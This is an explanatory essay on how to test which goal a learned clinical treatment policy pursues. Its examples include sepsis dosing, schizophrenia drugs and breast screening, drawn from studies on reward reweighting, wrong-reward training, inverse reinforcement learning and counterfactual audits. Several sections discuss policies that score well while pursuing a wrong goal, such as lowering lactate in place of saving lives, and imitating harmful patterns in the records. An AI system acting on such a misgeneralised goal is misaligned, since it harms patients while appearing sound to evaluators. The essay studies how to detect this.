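Outcome devaluation is psychologists' standard test of whether behaviour depends on the current value of its outcome. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food that did not depend on pressing. They then gave one group an aversion to the lever's food and a control group an aversion to the other food. In both of their experiments, the rats with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less than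 the controls when they could press the lever again.

Pressing the lever produced no food during this test, so the rats could not learn from new experience that pressing now led to something unpleasant. The control group was needed because an aversion to any food might have made rats press less. A later check confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

Psychologists usually call an animal's behaviour a habit if the animal keeps working for an outcome that has lost its value. An ordinary treatment policy is entirely habitual in this sense, but animals often aren't, even after long training, according to *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*.

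The test can be misleading if the change in value is too small. *The evaluation of devaluation* describes people who seemed to act from habit but also rated the devalued outcome as more appealing than other participants did, so they may still have wanted it. Similarly, a policy may be right to leave every dose unchanged if the lactate penalty is tiny.

Researchers could run the same kind of test on a treatment policy by freezing it, entering new reward weights, and comparing its doses for the same patients before and after the change. As a control, they could put weight on something that treatment can't affect, such as the patient's age on arrival, counted once. The doses should stay the same. To check that the real change in reward is large enough to affect dosing, they could train a separate policy on the new reward and see whether its doses differ from the original policy's by more than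 chance variation in training would explain.

### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, developed a way to store predictions that a system can reweight. They write the reward at each step as a weighted sum of features, *r* = φ · *w*. The features φ might record whether the patient survived, whether lactate was high and whether the treatment was heavy. The weights *w* give the points for each. If a patient in state *s* receives dose *a* and policy π chooses every later dose, the expected total reward is

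$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\psi^{\pi}(s,a)\cdot w,\qquad \psi^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left(\phi_0+\gamma\phi_1+\gamma^2\phi_2+\dots \mid s,a\right)$$

The successor features ψ are the expected discounted totals of each feature. Prasad and colleagues' formula for a policy's overall value has the same form, but successor features give separate totals for each state and dose, so a system can use them to choose treatment.

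The invented example below has one patient and two stored policies. Designers trained the first policy with a reward of 100 points for survival, and the second with the same reward minus 2 points for each step of heavy treatment. The new reward gives 100 points for survival and subtracts 1 point for each step with high lactate and 1 point for each step of heavy treatment, without discounting.

| Policy that chooses later doses | Dose now | Chance of survival | Steps with high lactate | Steps of heavy treatment | Survival score | New score |
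|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Low | 78% | 3 | 2 | 78 | 73 |
| Survival | High | 80% | 5 | 6 | 80 | 69 |
| Light treatment | Low | 77% | 2 | 1 | 77 | 74 |
| Light treatment | High | 79% | 4 | 3 | 79 | 72 |

The frozen survival policy gives the high dose, which scores 69 points under the new reward. If the system reweights that policy's predictions, it switches to the low dose, which scores 73. Reweighting takes only a few multiplications and no new training.

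### Combining stored policies

With two stored policies, the system can do better still. Generalised policy improvement looks up every stored policy's predictions and picks the dose with the highest value under any of them:

$$\pi(s)\in\arg\max_a\,\max_i\,Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

In the example it picks the low dose, with a predicted value of 74. At the next step it compares the predictions again, and may act on those of a different policy. Barreto and colleagues proved that if the predictions are exact, the combined policy does at least as well as every stored policy in every state. If each prediction may be wrong by up to ε, the guarantee weakens to

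$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)\ge\max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)-\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, errors of ε = 0.1 points could cause a loss of up to 20 points in a task that never ends. Over a stay of 18 steps, the same reasoning limits the loss to 36ε, or 3.6 points. But ε has to bound the error for every state and dose, including doses that doctors rarely gave, and taking the highest value across several policies makes the system more likely to act on an overestimate.

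A policy that does at least as well as the stored policies may still fall far short of the best policy for the new reward. Barreto and colleagues proved an upper limit on this shortfall, or regret, that grows with the distance between the new weights and the nearest weights used in training. In the example, with γ at 0.99, the limit is about 490 points on a scale where survival is worth 100. The actual regret may be small, but the theorem doesn't show that it is. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the guarantees to rewards that the features can't express exactly.

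Barreto and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to reach 4 of 12 targets, and it got better at reaching the other 8. However, the features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the system had been predicting its distance from the other 8 throughout training. Similarly, a treatment system can respond to a lactate penalty only if it has already learned to predict lactate, or something very close to it.

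The method also assumes that only the reward changes. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment in which people learned two sequences of three stimuli, each ending in a reward. The researchers then swapped the rewards in one condition and the third stimuli in the other, which changed where each sequence led. Stored successor predictions work well after the first change but are out of date after the second. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* notes that people have shown a similar difficulty. Moving a policy to a hospital where patients respond differently to vasopressors is a change of the second kind.

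### Schizophrenia drugs for every set of priorities

*Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions* (Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy, 2012) calculated the best treatment in advance for every possible weighting of the reward functions. It used part of the data from CATIE, a randomised trial that enrolled 1,493 people with schizophrenia, according to *Influences of race and clinical variables on psychiatric genetic research participation*. Most patients started on one of five drugs, chosen at random. If the drug didn't work or had intolerable side effects, they could switch to another, chosen at random from a set that depended on why they were switching.

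The reward combined symptoms with body mass index, because weight gain is a serious side effect of these drugs:

$$r=(1-\delta)\,r_{\text{symptoms}}+\delta\,r_{\text{weight}}$$

Each part ranged from 0 to 100, based on where the patient's final measurement ranked among all patients' measurements at the start of the trial. The table shows the best drug at the two extremes.

| Patients | Only symptoms count | Only body weight counts |
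|---|---|---|
| Starting treatment | Olanzapine | Ziprasidone |
| First drug did not work | Clozapine | Olanzapine, risperidone or quetiapine (analysed as one option) |
| First drug had intolerable side effects | Olanzapine, or risperidone if symptoms were milder | Ziprasidone |

Risperidone was best at intermediate weightings for patients who had stopped their first drug because of side effects. Clozapine was best for patients whose first drug hadn't worked, unless they cared strongly about their weight. These shifts fit earlier research on which drugs cause weight gain.

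Doctors can explain a weighting to patients as an exchange rate. At δ = 0.75, 1 point on the body-weight scale is worth 3 points on the symptom scale. An earlier poster by the same team, *Efficient RL with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Clinical Trial Analysis*, suggests recommending a treatment to patients who would give up up to 7 points of symptom relief for 1 point of better functioning.

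The exchange rate depends on the units. When Lizotte and colleagues multiplied the body-weight score by 50, the same three drugs appeared in the same order, but two of them were best only in a tiny range near δ = 0. A researcher who tested δ at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on could easily miss one.

They then added quality of life as a third reward. With the weight on body mass index fixed, changing how the remaining weight was split between symptoms and quality of life usually did not change which drug the policy chose. They suspect that the two are closely linked. The choice of drug would therefore reveal little about which of the two had more weight.

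Random assignment makes this evidence less vulnerable to confounding than hospital records are. But Lizotte and colleagues gave no measure of uncertainty for the policy and did not correct for bias from missing data, so the weightings at which the best drug changes may be inaccurate.

### Breast screening at different costs

In *Optimizing risk-based breast cancer screening policies with reinforcement learning*, Yala, Mikhael and colleagues (2022) built a policy called Tempo that takes as inputs the reward weights and an estimate of the patient's cancer risk, which a separate program can make from a mammogram. Tempo recommends when the patient should return, from six months to three years later.

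Yala's code page for the project, *Tempo*, defines the two parts of the reward as the average number of mammograms per year and the number of months by which the recommended screening would have preceded the actual diagnosis. In a lecture, *Seeing into the Future*, Yala (2022) gives the example of a high-risk patient whom Tempo calls back every six months, achieving detection six months earlier with four mammograms.

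Tempo's training method, envelope Q-learning, resembles generalised policy improvement. As it learns what to do under one weighting, it also checks whether choices learned for other weightings would score better.

The team trained Tempo at Massachusetts General Hospital and tested it on other patients there and at hospitals in Atlanta, Sweden and Taiwan. They report that clinicians can choose from a wide range of trade-offs without training a new policy. In Sweden, according to MIT News, Tempo detected cancer earlier than annual screening did, with 25% fewer mammograms. In Massachusetts, it recommended about one mammogram a year, with a simulated gain of roughly four and a half months.

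These gains depend on assuming that a mammogram on the recommended date would have found the cancer, provided the date fell after the patient's last clear scan. Still, screening is easier to simulate than sepsis treatment, because a mammogram barely affects how a cancer grows, while a dose of norepinephrine changes the patient's next state.

Studies of urinary infections have a different advantage because laboratories can test which antibiotics would work against each patient's bacteria. In *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes*, Boominathan, Oberst and Zhou found policies that did better than doctors on every measured outcome and made different trade-offs between those outcomes.

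Yala lists learning patients' and clinicians' preferences as an unsolved problem. *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)* (2026) proposes estimating each patient's weights from a questionnaire. Its method balances benefit against toxicity and lets the weights change between treatment stages.

### Mixed results in intensive care

*Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (Bansal and Sharma, 2025) tested three systems that take weights for mortality and length of stay as an input. It compared these systems with three fixed policies: a deep Q-network and conservative Q-learning, both trained with equal weights, and a policy that imitates doctors. It scored all six on MIMIC-IV records under 11 weightings.

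The two fixed policies trained with equal weights were not retrained when the reward changed, so this part of the study is a re-specification test of learned clinical policies. The test is narrow because each new reward only reweights the two parts of the training reward. The table shows some of the fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) scores, including only the best of the three adaptive systems.

| Weight on mortality | Adaptive system | Fixed deep Q-network | Fixed conservative Q-learning | Imitation of doctors |
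|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.588 | 0.567 | 0.590 | 0.601 |
| 0.1 | 0.643 | 0.568 | 0.581 | 0.594 |
| 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.571 | 0.546 | 0.565 |
| 1.0 | 0.529 | 0.574 | 0.502 | 0.529 |

Bansal and Sharma conclude that this adaptive system is more flexible than the fixed policies. It scored highest at weights from 0.1 to 0.7, though by only 0.001 at 0.7. When only mortality counted, it did no better than imitating doctors and worse than a fixed network trained to weight mortality and length of stay equally.

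Weighted importance sampling (WIS) gave nearly the opposite result at that weighting, with 0.913 for the adaptive system, 0.664 for the fixed network and 0.045 for imitation. The adaptive system's confidence interval was 0.621 wide, so neither estimator shows which policy is best.

A system could also score well without adjusting its doses to the weights. Bansal and Sharma report each adaptive system's score only under the weights it received as input. A better check would be to enter one set of weights and score the resulting doses under another. Under any reward, the system should score best when it receives the matching weights. If it scores the same whichever weights it receives, its doses probably don't depend on them.

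### What a responsive system can still get wrong

A system that passes such a check can choose treatments that suit the reward it is given, at least for outcomes it has learned to predict and patients like those in its records. Its predictions may still be wrong for other outcomes or patients. If it has learned to predict survival mainly from falling lactate, setting the reward's lactate weight to zero would make little difference, because it would still predict better survival from doses that lower lactate. The system could respond correctly to every change of weights and still choose the wrong treatment for patients whose lactate is high for harmless reasons.

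## Does a good or bad score reveal the goal a policy pursues?

Policies with very different goals can earn the same score, so a score alone does not reveal the goal. In some experiments on simulated robots, policies trained on deliberately wrong rewards did as well as policies trained on the correct reward.

### How a policy can earn a good score

A policy with a sound goal may score well under a new reward, but so may a policy without one, because the new reward may overlap with the old one. For example, a lactate penalty overlaps with Raghu and colleagues' reward formula.

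A policy may also mostly copy doctors, in which case it will score about as well as they do under any reward, whatever its designers rewarded. In *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2023), two learned sepsis policies each matched about 62% of doctors' recorded decisions, while doctors agreed with one another about 57% of the time on average. Some methods copy doctors by design. The one in *Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Offline Policy Learning and Evaluation* (2020) keeps the doctors' usual dose unless a statistical test favours another, and in sepsis it hardly deviated from their policy.

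Estimation error can also produce a good score, and *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* points out one source. The model assumes doctors pick doses at random, at the frequencies in the records. Doctors who have information about a patient that the model lacks will probably get better results than it estimates, so a policy can have a higher estimated value than theirs and still be worse.

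A good score is weaker evidence that a policy pursues the right goal when policies with other goals often score well too. Suppose that 10 of every 100 policies have learned to lower lactate and the other 90 have learned to save lives. Under a lactate penalty, 9 of the 10 score well, and so do 45 of the 90. Of the 54 policies that score well, 9 have the wrong goal, so a good score on this test raises the probability of the wrong goal from 10% to 17%.

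### Good scores from wrong rewards

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained policies on stored records after replacing the true rewards with wrong ones. The wrong rewards were either all zero, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with their signs reversed. They then ran the trained policies and scored them by the true reward. Their main experiments covered five training methods, 15 sets of records from simulated walking robots and 15 from a simulated robot arm. They trained about 16,000 policies in all.

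One of the robots, the hopper, has a single leg and must move forward quickly without falling. Its true reward gives a point for every time step it stays up, adds points for speed and subtracts a little for effort. The reversed reward therefore penalises it for staying up and for moving forward.

The table shows results for ATAC, a training method designed to be cautious. An expert scores about 100 and random behaviour about 0.

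| Robot and source of records | Average in records | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, one mediocre policy | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Walker, one mediocre policy | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Hopper, many different policies | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Half-cheetah, mediocre and expert policies | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

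In the first row, all three wrong rewards produced better policies than the true reward did, and far better ones than imitation. In 13 of the 15 sets of walking records, ATAC at least matched the average in the records under all three wrong rewards. Training penalised the hopper that scored 91.5 for moving forward and staying up, but anyone who saw only its score would assume that training had rewarded both.

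### Why the wrong rewards did so little damage

Part of the explanation is that the training methods are cautious. A pessimistic method lowers its value estimates for actions with little data behind them, to avoid overvaluing them. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that this encourages the policy to stay within the data.

Li and colleagues proved that a sufficiently pessimistic method approximately solves a problem with a constraint. If *r̃* is the reward in the records, right or wrong, the problem is

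$$\max_{\pi}\;V^{\tilde r}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_{\pi}(\text{ever leaving the recorded states and actions})=0$$

When the reward is zero everywhere, every policy has the same value, so the constraint alone determines which policy is learned. The resulting tendency to stay close to the training data has been called a survival instinct, though the term doesn't refer to staying alive.

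Whether that tendency is useful depends on the records. The hopper's recordings stop when it falls, so bad runs are short, and a policy can stay in states like those recorded for long only by keeping the hopper up. The mediocre recordings lasted 457 steps on average, but the policy trained on them with zero reward kept the hopper up for nearly all of the 1,000 steps allowed. Imitation did worse because it copies each action without accounting for where the action leads.

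The half-cheetah's recordings all last 1,000 steps, however badly it runs. Staying within the recorded behaviour does not favour good running, so the reward mattered much more. The reward also mattered more for the hopper when the recordings came from many different policies, which had found several ways of staying up.

The way the team tuned the method limits what the experiment shows. For each set of records and each reward, they tested different settings for how cautious the method was and kept the one with the best true score, so the true reward influenced even the "wrong-reward" policies. There were at most four settings to choose from, but a hospital could not choose this way, because it could not try the policies on patients.

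The team also deleted the falls from the hopper and walker records before training on wrong rewards, because a policy could otherwise have stayed close to the recorded data by falling. With the true reward, deleting the falls made little difference to ATAC, but conservative Q-learning, the method in Rhee's stroke study, did much worse. On the walker's mediocre records, its score dropped from 81.4 to 2.1, almost the same as with zero reward (2.0). Conservative Q-learning's failure there under wrong rewards may therefore have come from the missing falls and not from the rewards.

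### Where the effect disappears

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) had independently found part of this effect in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*. On mediocre hopper records, their policy scored 1,152 with the true reward, 1,193 when every step earned the same average reward, and 964 when every step earned zero. On records of an agent travelling to random places in a maze, it scored 135 with the true reward but 31 and 35 with the other two rewards, worse than moving at random (45). They attribute the good results on expert records to the similarity between many offline methods and imitation.

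Later work supports the view that the effect depends on the records. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested the same three wrong rewards on new robot-arm records from agents that were still learning. Li and colleagues had used two of the same tasks, but their records came mostly from a competent program with random noise added to its movements. Both teams used implicit Q-learning on these tasks.

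| Task | Source of records | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | Competent program with noise | 93% | 84% | 73% | 52% |
| Open a drawer | Agents still learning | 100% | 26% | 22% | 0% |
| Close a box | Competent program with noise | 58% | 54% | 40% | 23% |
| Close a box | Agents still learning | 93% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The figures are success rates. The second team wanted records on which the reward matters, so its results are not a random sample. Li and colleagues also ended each recording as soon as the arm succeeded, and they note that the records would generally not have had the helpful bias otherwise.

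*Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), a study of job scheduling, provides similar evidence. Policies learned well from records of random schedules only if the records ran to completion and the reward matched the real aim of finishing early. When either condition failed, the advantage of random records shrank or reversed.

### Would it happen with patients?

In *Flexible Blood Glucose Control*, Emerson, James and colleagues (2025) ran a related test on insulin dosing for three simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. Their system learns a patient's preferences from labels on past data. They reversed a growing share of the labels, and results deteriorated significantly only when every label was reversed. The policy still did well with 80% of the labels reversed, even though the labels then favoured, on average, the opposite of what the patient wanted.

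This is weaker evidence than it looks. The system also keeps its doses close to those of a second policy, which the team had trained on a standard measure of glucose risk, so a sensible goal always influences its doses.

In another experiment, Emerson and colleagues rewarded larger insulin doses in the two hours before meals. The policy instead raised the dose after meals. The share of time that glucose was in the healthy range after meals still rose from 33% to 44%, so the improvement did not show that the policy had done what it was rewarded for. Doses in the records varied twice as much after meals as before them, and Emerson and colleagues suggest that the policy could not learn to change doses where the recorded doses varied little.

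Unlike the hopper's records, intensive care records include deaths, so a policy can stay close to the recorded data while the patient dies. A long record is not a sign of success either, since patients who recover quickly go home. The half-cheetah is probably a better comparison. On its mediocre records, ATAC trained with wrong rewards scored 41 to 43, about the same as imitation. By analogy, a cautious sepsis policy trained on a poor reward would probably act much like the doctors, and could still score respectably in a re-specification test.

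Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a routine control. They also propose a measure of how much the records alone contribute to a good score, which divides the best achievable score by how far the worst wrong-reward policy falls short of it. Taking 100 as the best score, the measure is about 12 (100/8.5) for the hopper's mediocre records and 1.7 (100/59) for the half-cheetah's mixed ones. A sepsis team could train policies on zero and reversed survival rewards, using the same records and method, and estimate survival under each. If the policy trained on the real reward does not clearly beat them, its good score is not evidence that it learned anything from the reward.

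In Tan and colleagues' study, the policy trained on survival and the one trained on SOFA and lactate had nearly identical results. Perhaps both rewards capture the same aim, but the shared records and cautious training method could also have produced much of the similarity. Only a control policy trained on a random reward would distinguish these explanations, and the study's control instead gave random doses.

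### What a bad score can mean

A bad score has at least six possible causes, and several can apply at once.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate trade-off | The policy still leads doctors on survival, and retraining on the new reward costs some survival | Another policy does better on both rewards |
| Misspecified training reward | The policy leads on its training reward but not on a better measure of the same goal, such as survival at 90 days | The lead holds under the better measures |
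| Lack of capability | The policy does badly on its training reward too, and its doses serve no other plausible goal | The policy skilfully achieves some goal in the same patients |
| Too few comparable patients | The effective sample size is tiny, or estimators disagree | Several estimators agree, with narrow intervals and enough patients |
| Faulty alternative reward | Maximum doses score well, or clinicians approve of the treatment that scored worst | Absurd policies score badly, and clinicians object to the same treatment as the reward does |
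| Goal misgeneralisation | In new patients, survival falls far below what is achievable while the doses competently serve another goal | The policy still does well on survival in the new patients |

It makes sense to check the number of comparable patients first, because most of the other evidence depends on the estimates. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) lists small effective samples among the main problems of judging policies from old records, along with confounding and badly chosen rewards. Scoring a few absurd policies also takes little effort. The team should then score policies trained from other random starting points, in case the bad result was due to chance in training.

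The score may remain low after these checks even though the policy still does better than doctors on survival among patients like those in its records. In that case, goal misgeneralisation cannot have lowered the score for these patients, because by definition it produces a poor result on the training reward. A trade-off or a misspecified reward is a more likely cause. The policy may still misgeneralise elsewhere, but testing for that requires different patients.

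Even then, the last row is hard to establish, because it requires an estimate of achievable survival in the new patients and a plausible candidate for the other goal. A low lactate score is also evidence against the suspicion that the policy has learned to lower lactate.

### Why behaviour in one setting fits many goals

Researchers who try to work out a reward from behaviour call the problem inverse reinforcement learning. In 2000, Ng and Russell proved a theorem that shows how little one setting reveals. A policy is optimal for a reward *R* if, in every state *s*, no other action *a* would lead to a higher expected total:

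$$Q_R^{\pi}(s,\pi(s))\;\ge\;Q_R^{\pi}(s,a)\quad\text{for all } s \text{ and } a$$

If the policy and the environment stay fixed, each side of a condition is a weighted sum of the rewards in different states. The conditions therefore rule out some rewards but usually leave infinitely many, always including a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal.

Take an invented patient for whom the policy chooses a dose with an 80% chance of survival and two steps of high lactate. The alternative has a 78% chance and four such steps. If survival is worth *a* points and each high-lactate step costs *b*, the choice is optimal when

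$$0.80a-2b\;\ge\;0.78a-4b$$

This holds for any non-negative *a* and *b*, so the choice is consistent with a policy that pursues only survival, only lactate or any mixture of the two.

A second patient is more informative because the policy chooses an 80% chance of survival with five high-lactate steps over a 76% chance with three. This choice is optimal only if *a* is at least 50 times *b*, so a high-lactate step can count for no more than 2 percentage points of survival. Lactate alone can no longer explain the policy's choices, but many mixtures of survival and lactate still can.

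Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a method. They separate two kinds of ambiguity. One, the choice of units for the reward, is harmless because it never changes behaviour. The other arises when the observed choices are consistent with two rewards that would lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

In one example, an agent always takes the shortest path to one square of a grid. It might value only that square, or also another square on the way. Moving the walls so that the agent has to choose between the two squares reveals which explanation is right.

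They tested the idea on a grid of 100 squares, with one worth 10 points, five worth 1 point each and the rest worth nothing. Using behaviour from a single maze, even the best estimate was wrong by more than 5 points for at least one square. They also proved that an observer who can design any environment needs only a few environments, because the number required grows with the logarithm of the number of states. A follow-up, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), applies the same approach to a series of tasks.

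The method assumes that the agent behaves optimally in every new environment. A frozen treatment policy does not meet this assumption because, unlike a person, it does not replan when the environment changes. If norepinephrine works half as well in a new hospital's patients, the policy still gives the same dose in the same recorded state. An observer who assumes that the policy has adapted will infer the wrong goal. New hospitals can still help by supplying patients in unusual states, but a strange dose in those states may only mean that the policy had too little data to learn from.

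### If the agent may be irrational

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the agent is good at pursuing its goal. They describe an agent by a reward *R* and a planner *p* that turns the reward into a policy π, so that *p*(*R*) = π. For any observed policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. A policy that saves lives could therefore come from a reward for survival and a competent planner, or from a reward for death and a planner that is bad at maximising it.

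More observations cannot settle which goal a policy pursues, because each explanation predicts the same behaviour everywhere. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. One of the simplest is that the agent has no preferences and just follows the observed rule. Another reverses both the reward and the planner, and is about as simple as the sensible explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs extra assumptions about what counts as reasonable, and that these cannot be inferred from behaviour alone.

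Their subject is human preferences, and designers know far more about a learned policy than anyone knows about a person. Designers have the policy's training reward and the program that trained it, so they can dismiss the idea that a policy trained on survival is trying to cause death and failing. But the wrong-reward experiments show that this knowledge is less decisive than it seems. In a small grid example, Li and colleagues' training method produced the same policy from all three wrong rewards. The method acted there as a planner that ignores the reward, so knowing the reward would not have revealed what the policy did.

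### Judging a policy without knowing its goal

Doctors could reasonably reply that they don't need to know a policy's goal. If its doses damage patients' kidneys, it is a bad policy, whether it targets lactate levels, copies doctors or has no goal. Festor and colleagues could count the AI Clinician's hazardous doses without knowing its goal. Rescoring can also expose harm without identifying a goal, if the estimates are sound and the new reward measures something patients care about.

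This reply is convincing for patients like those in the evaluation. A theory about the goal is useful when a hospital has to predict how the policy will treat kinds of patients it hasn't been tested on. For example, a policy that aims to lower lactate should overtreat patients whose lactate is high for harmless reasons.

Finding harm also doesn't show how to remove it. Li and colleagues warn that a cautious method can pick up biases from the records it learns from, and that training with a different reward may not easily correct them. This may be another reason the safety penalties changed Festor and colleagues' system so little. A team that finds harmful behavior by rescoring may need different records as well as a different reward to correct it.

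## Which tests separate the possible goals more directly?

In the most direct tests, survival remains the measure of success, and researchers study patients for whom the possible goals would lead to different treatments. In CoinRun, researchers separated the possible goals by moving the coin. They can't create such patients in a hospital, but they can simulate them, alter the records of real patients, or search for real patients who already fit. Simulated patients and altered records are useful only if they resemble patients who could exist.

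### The adrenaline test

Suppose designers trained a policy on survival but suspect that it learned to lower lactate instead. To test this, they need a patient with high lactate but good circulation, a combination that adrenaline can produce.

Nobody seems to have run this test on a sepsis policy, so the numbers here are invented. Researchers would start with a simulated patient who has normal blood pressure, good urine output and a lactate of 1.5 mmol/L. They would raise the patient's adrenaline, as if the body were releasing more of it, and let the simulator calculate the effects. Lactate would rise to 6 mmol/L while the organs still got enough blood. The adrenaline should not come from a drip, because the policy could then lower lactate by cutting the dose.

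In this simulator, another litre of fluid lowers the patient's lactate from 6 to 5 but sometimes causes fluid on the lungs. Survival is 90% without the extra litre and 84% with it. A policy that seeks survival should withhold the fluid, and one that seeks low lactate should give it. This test works only if the fluid lowers lactate in the simulator, because otherwise a policy good at lowering lactate would have no reason to give it.

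A policy might also give fluid to everyone, so the researchers add three comparison patients.

| Policy | High lactate, good circulation (test patient) | High lactate, poor circulation | Normal lactate, good circulation | Normal lactate, poor circulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks survival | No fluid | Fluid | No fluid | Fluid |
| Seeks low lactate | Fluid | Fluid | No fluid | No fluid |
| Seeks normal blood pressure | No fluid | Fluid | No fluid | Fluid |
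| Treats everyone | Fluid | Fluid | Fluid | Fluid |

Survival and low lactate require different treatment in two of the four patients, but survival and normal blood pressure require the same treatment in all four if poor circulation always shows up as low blood pressure. To separate survival from normal blood pressure, the researchers would need another patient, such as one who is well but always has low blood pressure.

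The test also needs reference policies with known rewards. The researchers reward one policy for survival and another for low lactate, training both in a simulator where patients like the test patient are common. Both policies receive the same variables as the frozen policy. If the test works, their doses should match the first two rows of the table.

If the survival reference also gives the test patient fluid, the input variables probably don't show that the patient's circulation is good. In that case, the frozen policy couldn't have detected it either, and its choice wouldn't be evidence about its goal. This could easily happen with a policy that has no capillary refill reading, like Raghu and colleagues'. The researchers should also vary the adrenaline level and repeat the test with policies trained from other random starting points.

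Suppose the frozen policy treats ordinary patients well but matches the low-lactate row, and 84% of its test patients survive, compared with 90% under the survival reference. That would be good evidence of goal misgeneralisation, although someone would still have to judge whether a loss of six percentage points is large enough. If the training reward had included a lactate term, the same doses would suggest a misspecified reward instead. Erratic doses would suggest that the policy can't handle such unfamiliar patients. If the policy withholds the fluid, it isn't simply lowering lactate in these patients, but it may still have some other wrong goal.

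### Changing lactate in real records

The closest published experiment is the Counterfactual Clinical Audit in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026). The audit changes measurements in real patients' histories and checks whether the doses recommended by two learned sepsis policies move in the direction that guidelines suggest.

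When doctors move a dying patient to comfort care, they stop trying to prolong life and withdraw vasopressors, often while lactate is very high. The records don't label these decisions, so a policy could learn that high lactate calls for less treatment. Ren and Liao call this problem "toxic mimicry".

The first model, MedDT, learned to imitate doctors from 24-hour histories that included the earlier doses. The second, HCT-RL, had no access to earlier doses. It combined imitation with conservative Q-learning and gave less weight to the doses that doctors chose most often.

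For the lactate test, Ren and Liao replaced every lactate reading in a patient's history with one fixed value and left everything else unchanged. They did this for 15 values and averaged the recommended treatment over all test patients. HCT-RL's average treatment rose with each increase in lactate, by about 10% in total. MedDT's fell by about 15% at moderate to high lactate and then partly recovered. MedDT had scored better on the usual measures, with doses closer to doctors' and a slightly higher value under fitted Q-evaluation (65.3 against 63.4).

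When lactate rose, MedDT recommended less treatment, but the test combined fluid and vasopressors into one number, so the drop could have come from either. The paper's abstract describes it as a reduction in vasopressors. Another part of the audit measured vasopressors separately. It lowered the blood pressure in patients' records, either alone or while also raising heart rate and lactate. On newer records from the same hospital, MedDT recommended less vasopressor when all three worsened than when only blood pressure did. On the original records, its recommendations were almost the same in both cases.

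The comfort-care explanation is plausible but untested. Ren and Liao prepared their data the same way as Komorowski and colleagues, who removed patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment. If Ren and Liao kept that step, they had already excluded many of the suspected cases. They could test the explanation by retraining MedDT with and without patients who probably received comfort care.

A more basic problem with using the audit to test goals is that a policy that seeks only low lactate would pass the lactate test, because it would treat more whenever lactate rose. HCT-RL passed with a rank correlation of 1.00, but the same response would count as a warning in the adrenaline test if the patient had good circulation. MedDT's failure isn't clear evidence of goal misgeneralisation either, because its designers trained it to copy doctors and it may have done so accurately.

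### Why an altered history may be impossible

In real patients, a severe rise in lactate usually comes with changes in blood acidity, and often in blood pressure and urine output. But Ren and Liao's altered patients can have extreme lactate for a whole day while every other reading stays normal. Ren and Liao acknowledge that their method assumes each measurement can change independently.

The lowest lactate values may also be impossible. The test varied lactate from two standard deviations below the average to five above. If readings averaged 2.5 mmol/L with a standard deviation of 2, that range would be −1.5 to 12.5 mmol/L, and a concentration can't be negative. The percentage changes for both models are measured from the treatment at this lowest point.

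The alteration may have helped cause MedDT's result. If a patient had normal lactate and therefore received almost no treatment, the altered history shows a day of severely high lactate during which doctors did almost nothing, which looks much like comfort care. Unlike HCT-RL, MedDT took those earlier doses as input.

A simulator can avoid some of these contradictions by changing the cause, such as adrenaline, and calculating all the readings that follow from it.

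### Simulators in which survival is known

A simulator can also show what happens after each dose. *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas) describes one built from the records of about 17,000 patients, with a design that closely follows the AI Clinician's. It has 716 patient states and the usual 25 combinations of doses. Survival earns 1 point and death 0, without discounting, so a policy's average score is its survival rate. Researchers can measure that rate by running the policy in the simulator, without off-policy evaluation.

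| Policy in ICU-Sepsis | Survival |
|---|---|
| Random doses | 78% |
| Clinicians' policy, estimated from the records | 78% |
| Five standard learning algorithms | 79% to 86% |
| Best possible policy | 88% |

Random doses do as well as doctors in ICU-Sepsis because of how the simulator handles rare treatments. If doctors gave a dose fewer than about 20 times in some state, the simulator replaces that dose's effect with the average effect of the more common doses. A policy could order the maximum vasopressor dose for a patient who hardly needs any, and the simulated patient would respond as if given ordinary care. The simulator is therefore likely to underestimate the harm from a policy with a dangerous goal.

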